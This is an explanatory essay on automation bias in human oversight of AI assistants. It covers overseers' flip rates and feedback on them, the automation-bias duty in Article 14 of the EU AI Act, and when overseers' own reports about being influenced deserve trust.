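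A design that reduces the assistant's influence may also reduce accuracy. In the earlier example, the assistant was right on 800 of 1,000 items, and the overseer scored 82% by accepting 95% of its right verdicts and catching 30% of its mistakes. Suppose answering first makes her more stubborn, so she accepts 88% of its right verdicts and catches 50% of its mistakes. She gets 704 + 100 = 804 items right, or 80.4%. The new design is better if a missed mistake does much more harm than a false alarm, but worse if they do equal harm.

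A record of the overseer's first verdict more clearly helps her describe her own judgement, because she can look the verdict up instead of relying on memory. The record will not show how months of earlier use of the assistant affected that verdict, and it helps only if someone consults it.

### Showing overseers their own results

An employer could also measure an overseer's flip rate and tell her the result. Research on other kinds of self-knowledge suggests this might help. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler and colleagues, students expected to finish their work sooner than they did, but predicted more accurately when told to consider how long similar work had taken them before. Pronin cites this as a case where looking at past behaviour corrects a mistake caused by looking at one's intentions. She also cites evidence that a college student's roommates are better than the student at predicting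 how long the student's romantic relationship will last.

Feedback may change behaviour too. In a 2002 study by Leanne Son Hing and colleagues, people who became aware of their unconscious prejudice then behaved with less prejudice than people who had little to begin with. They may have corrected their bias or overcorrected it. Students in Sagarin and Cialdini's research resisted misleading advertisements best after seeing that one had just fooled them.

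A direct test with overseers would measure everyone's flip rate, tell a randomly chosen half their own result, and ask everyone to predict their rate on new cases. The researchers would then have to measure the rate again on those cases, because the feedback might have changed it. Suppose a reviewer thinks her flip rate is 30 points, learns that it was 50, and predicts 50 for the new cases. If the feedback makes her so much more careful that her rate falls to 15, her error grows from 20 points to 35, even though the assistant sways her less than before.

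A third group could receive the team's average instead of their own results. If they predicted their own flip rates as well as the overseers who received personal feedback, that feedback would have taught overseers nothing specific to themselves. Some of the new cases should also have known answers, because an overseer who responds to feedback by ignoring all advice will have a low flip rate but may make more mistakes.

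Employers can also tell overseers which of their past verdicts turned out to be wrong. Gaube and colleagues list feedback on past outcomes among the things that help overseers interpret signs of a problem. A reviewer might learn from this feedback that vague summaries often hide serious faults. She could then judge better without learning how often such summaries had persuaded her.

### What the EU AI Act requires

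Article 14 of the EU AI Act nevertheless relies on awareness. It requires the companies that develop high-risk AI systems to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

This duty does not apply yet. An amending law, which came into force on 27 July 2026 according to Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI*, postponed the rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to publish technical standards on how providers can comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

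In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe that the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They criticise the provision partly because it gives the duty to providers, when the organisations that use the system should bear it instead, or at least share it. Providers control a system's design and instructions, but workload, training and deadlines also affect automation bias, and the organisations using the system control those. The Act already requires these organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training, which Laux and Ruschemeier argue should include awareness of the bias.

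They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to issue a notice. The experiments on one-sided writing assistants suggest that a notice may achieve little. It could even falsely reassure an overseer who reads about automation bias, searches her thoughts for it and finds nothing. In a 2005 study by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, which Pronin cites, people who were more confident in their own objectivity were also more likely to discriminate against women applying to be chief of police.

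Awareness is also hard to prove, because it is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act requires oversight to be effective, so automation bias could count as evidence that the provider or employer had failed to make overseers aware of it. But a single decision rarely shows that someone was biased, and re-creating the work as an experiment after something has gone wrong would be slow and expensive. They expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine what overseers were told or use time stamps to check whether they had rushed.

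People sometimes can't agree on what an unbiased decision would have been. In one of their examples, a hiring system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's fairness threshold of 80%. An employer might still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't depend on the provider's threshold. It would then be unclear whether an overseer who approved the list had trusted the system too much.

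Because the Act mentions only one bias, providers might also design systems that push overseers toward the opposite error of rejecting the AI's output too often. This would harm the employer and might harm people whose cases the AI had judged correctly. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this risk to keep decisions in human hands.

### Could measurement satisfy the law?

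Given the wording of Article 14, a provider probably couldn't comply by testing overseers and keeping the results from them. But it could share the results to make overseers aware of the influence. For example, a hospital could tell a radiologist that she accepted 14 of the 20 mistakes planted in the AI system's output last month. This would be more informative than a general warning, and a regulator could inspect the result. Twenty cases are too few to estimate precisely how often she misses mistakes, but enough to show that she misses some.

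Laux and Ruschemeier say that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias might be the "gold standard", but given the cost, they doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would demand it for every high-risk system. Instead, they suggest a checklist of causes and remedies based on current research. Every system could have a checklist, with tests added where a missed mistake could do serious harm. Providers could supply the test cases, and the organisations using the system could run them under their own deadlines and workloads, which a test in the provider's office would not reproduce.

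Measurement would also let employers use remedies that don't involve awareness. A lighter workload may reduce automation bias without teaching overseers about it, and Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act's wording leaves such measures out. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how much it reduces harm, so by their standard a remedy that overseers never notice could still succeed.

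Parts of EU law already depend on how much a machine influences a person. The AI Act exempts some systems from its high-risk rules if they are not meant to replace or influence an assessment a person has already completed without proper human review. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify, and Laux and Ruschemeier note that it is unclear how anyone would prove a lack of influence. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions. In a case about credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a decision can fall under this restriction if the automated result was decisive, even if a person could have decided otherwise. An overseer's statement that she made up her own mind is weak evidence about whether the system influenced her or whether its result was decisive. A trial that withholds the system's output at random could provide much better evidence.

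### Why keep asking overseers?

Collecting a self-report takes less than a minute, because the reviewer only has to say whether anything about the summary affected how she worked. Measuring a flip rate to within five points takes about 1,600 judgements, and small organisations may be unable to run a trial that large.

Overseers can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. In the guided interviews, some of Petitmengin and colleagues' participants said they had mentally laid one face over the other, like a tracing. Others had imagined saying hello to each woman and how she would react. A count of which faces they chose would not have suggested either method. Similarly, a reviewer might mention that she stops reading once the assistant has listed three faults, because it rarely finds a fourth. Her employer could then plant a serious fault in fourth place and see whether reviewers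 miss it. Her report would be useful even if she were wrong about her habits, as long as someone tested it.

Some of overseers' reports about what influenced them deserve more trust than others. Overseers who apply the same written criteria every day may know fairly well how much weight they gave each one, as people did when choosing homes, especially if their employer asks about specific steps soon after the decision. "Which files did you open before you read the summary?" is a better question than "Did the summary influence you?", and the employer can check the answer against the computer's logs.

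An overseer's report that the assistant influenced a verdict is usually more useful than a denial. The report may be mistaken, as when Nisbett and Wilson's students blamed a noisy saw for lowering their ratings of a film, but it gives the employer something to investigate. A denial doesn't, and people who were influenced without noticing would also deny it.
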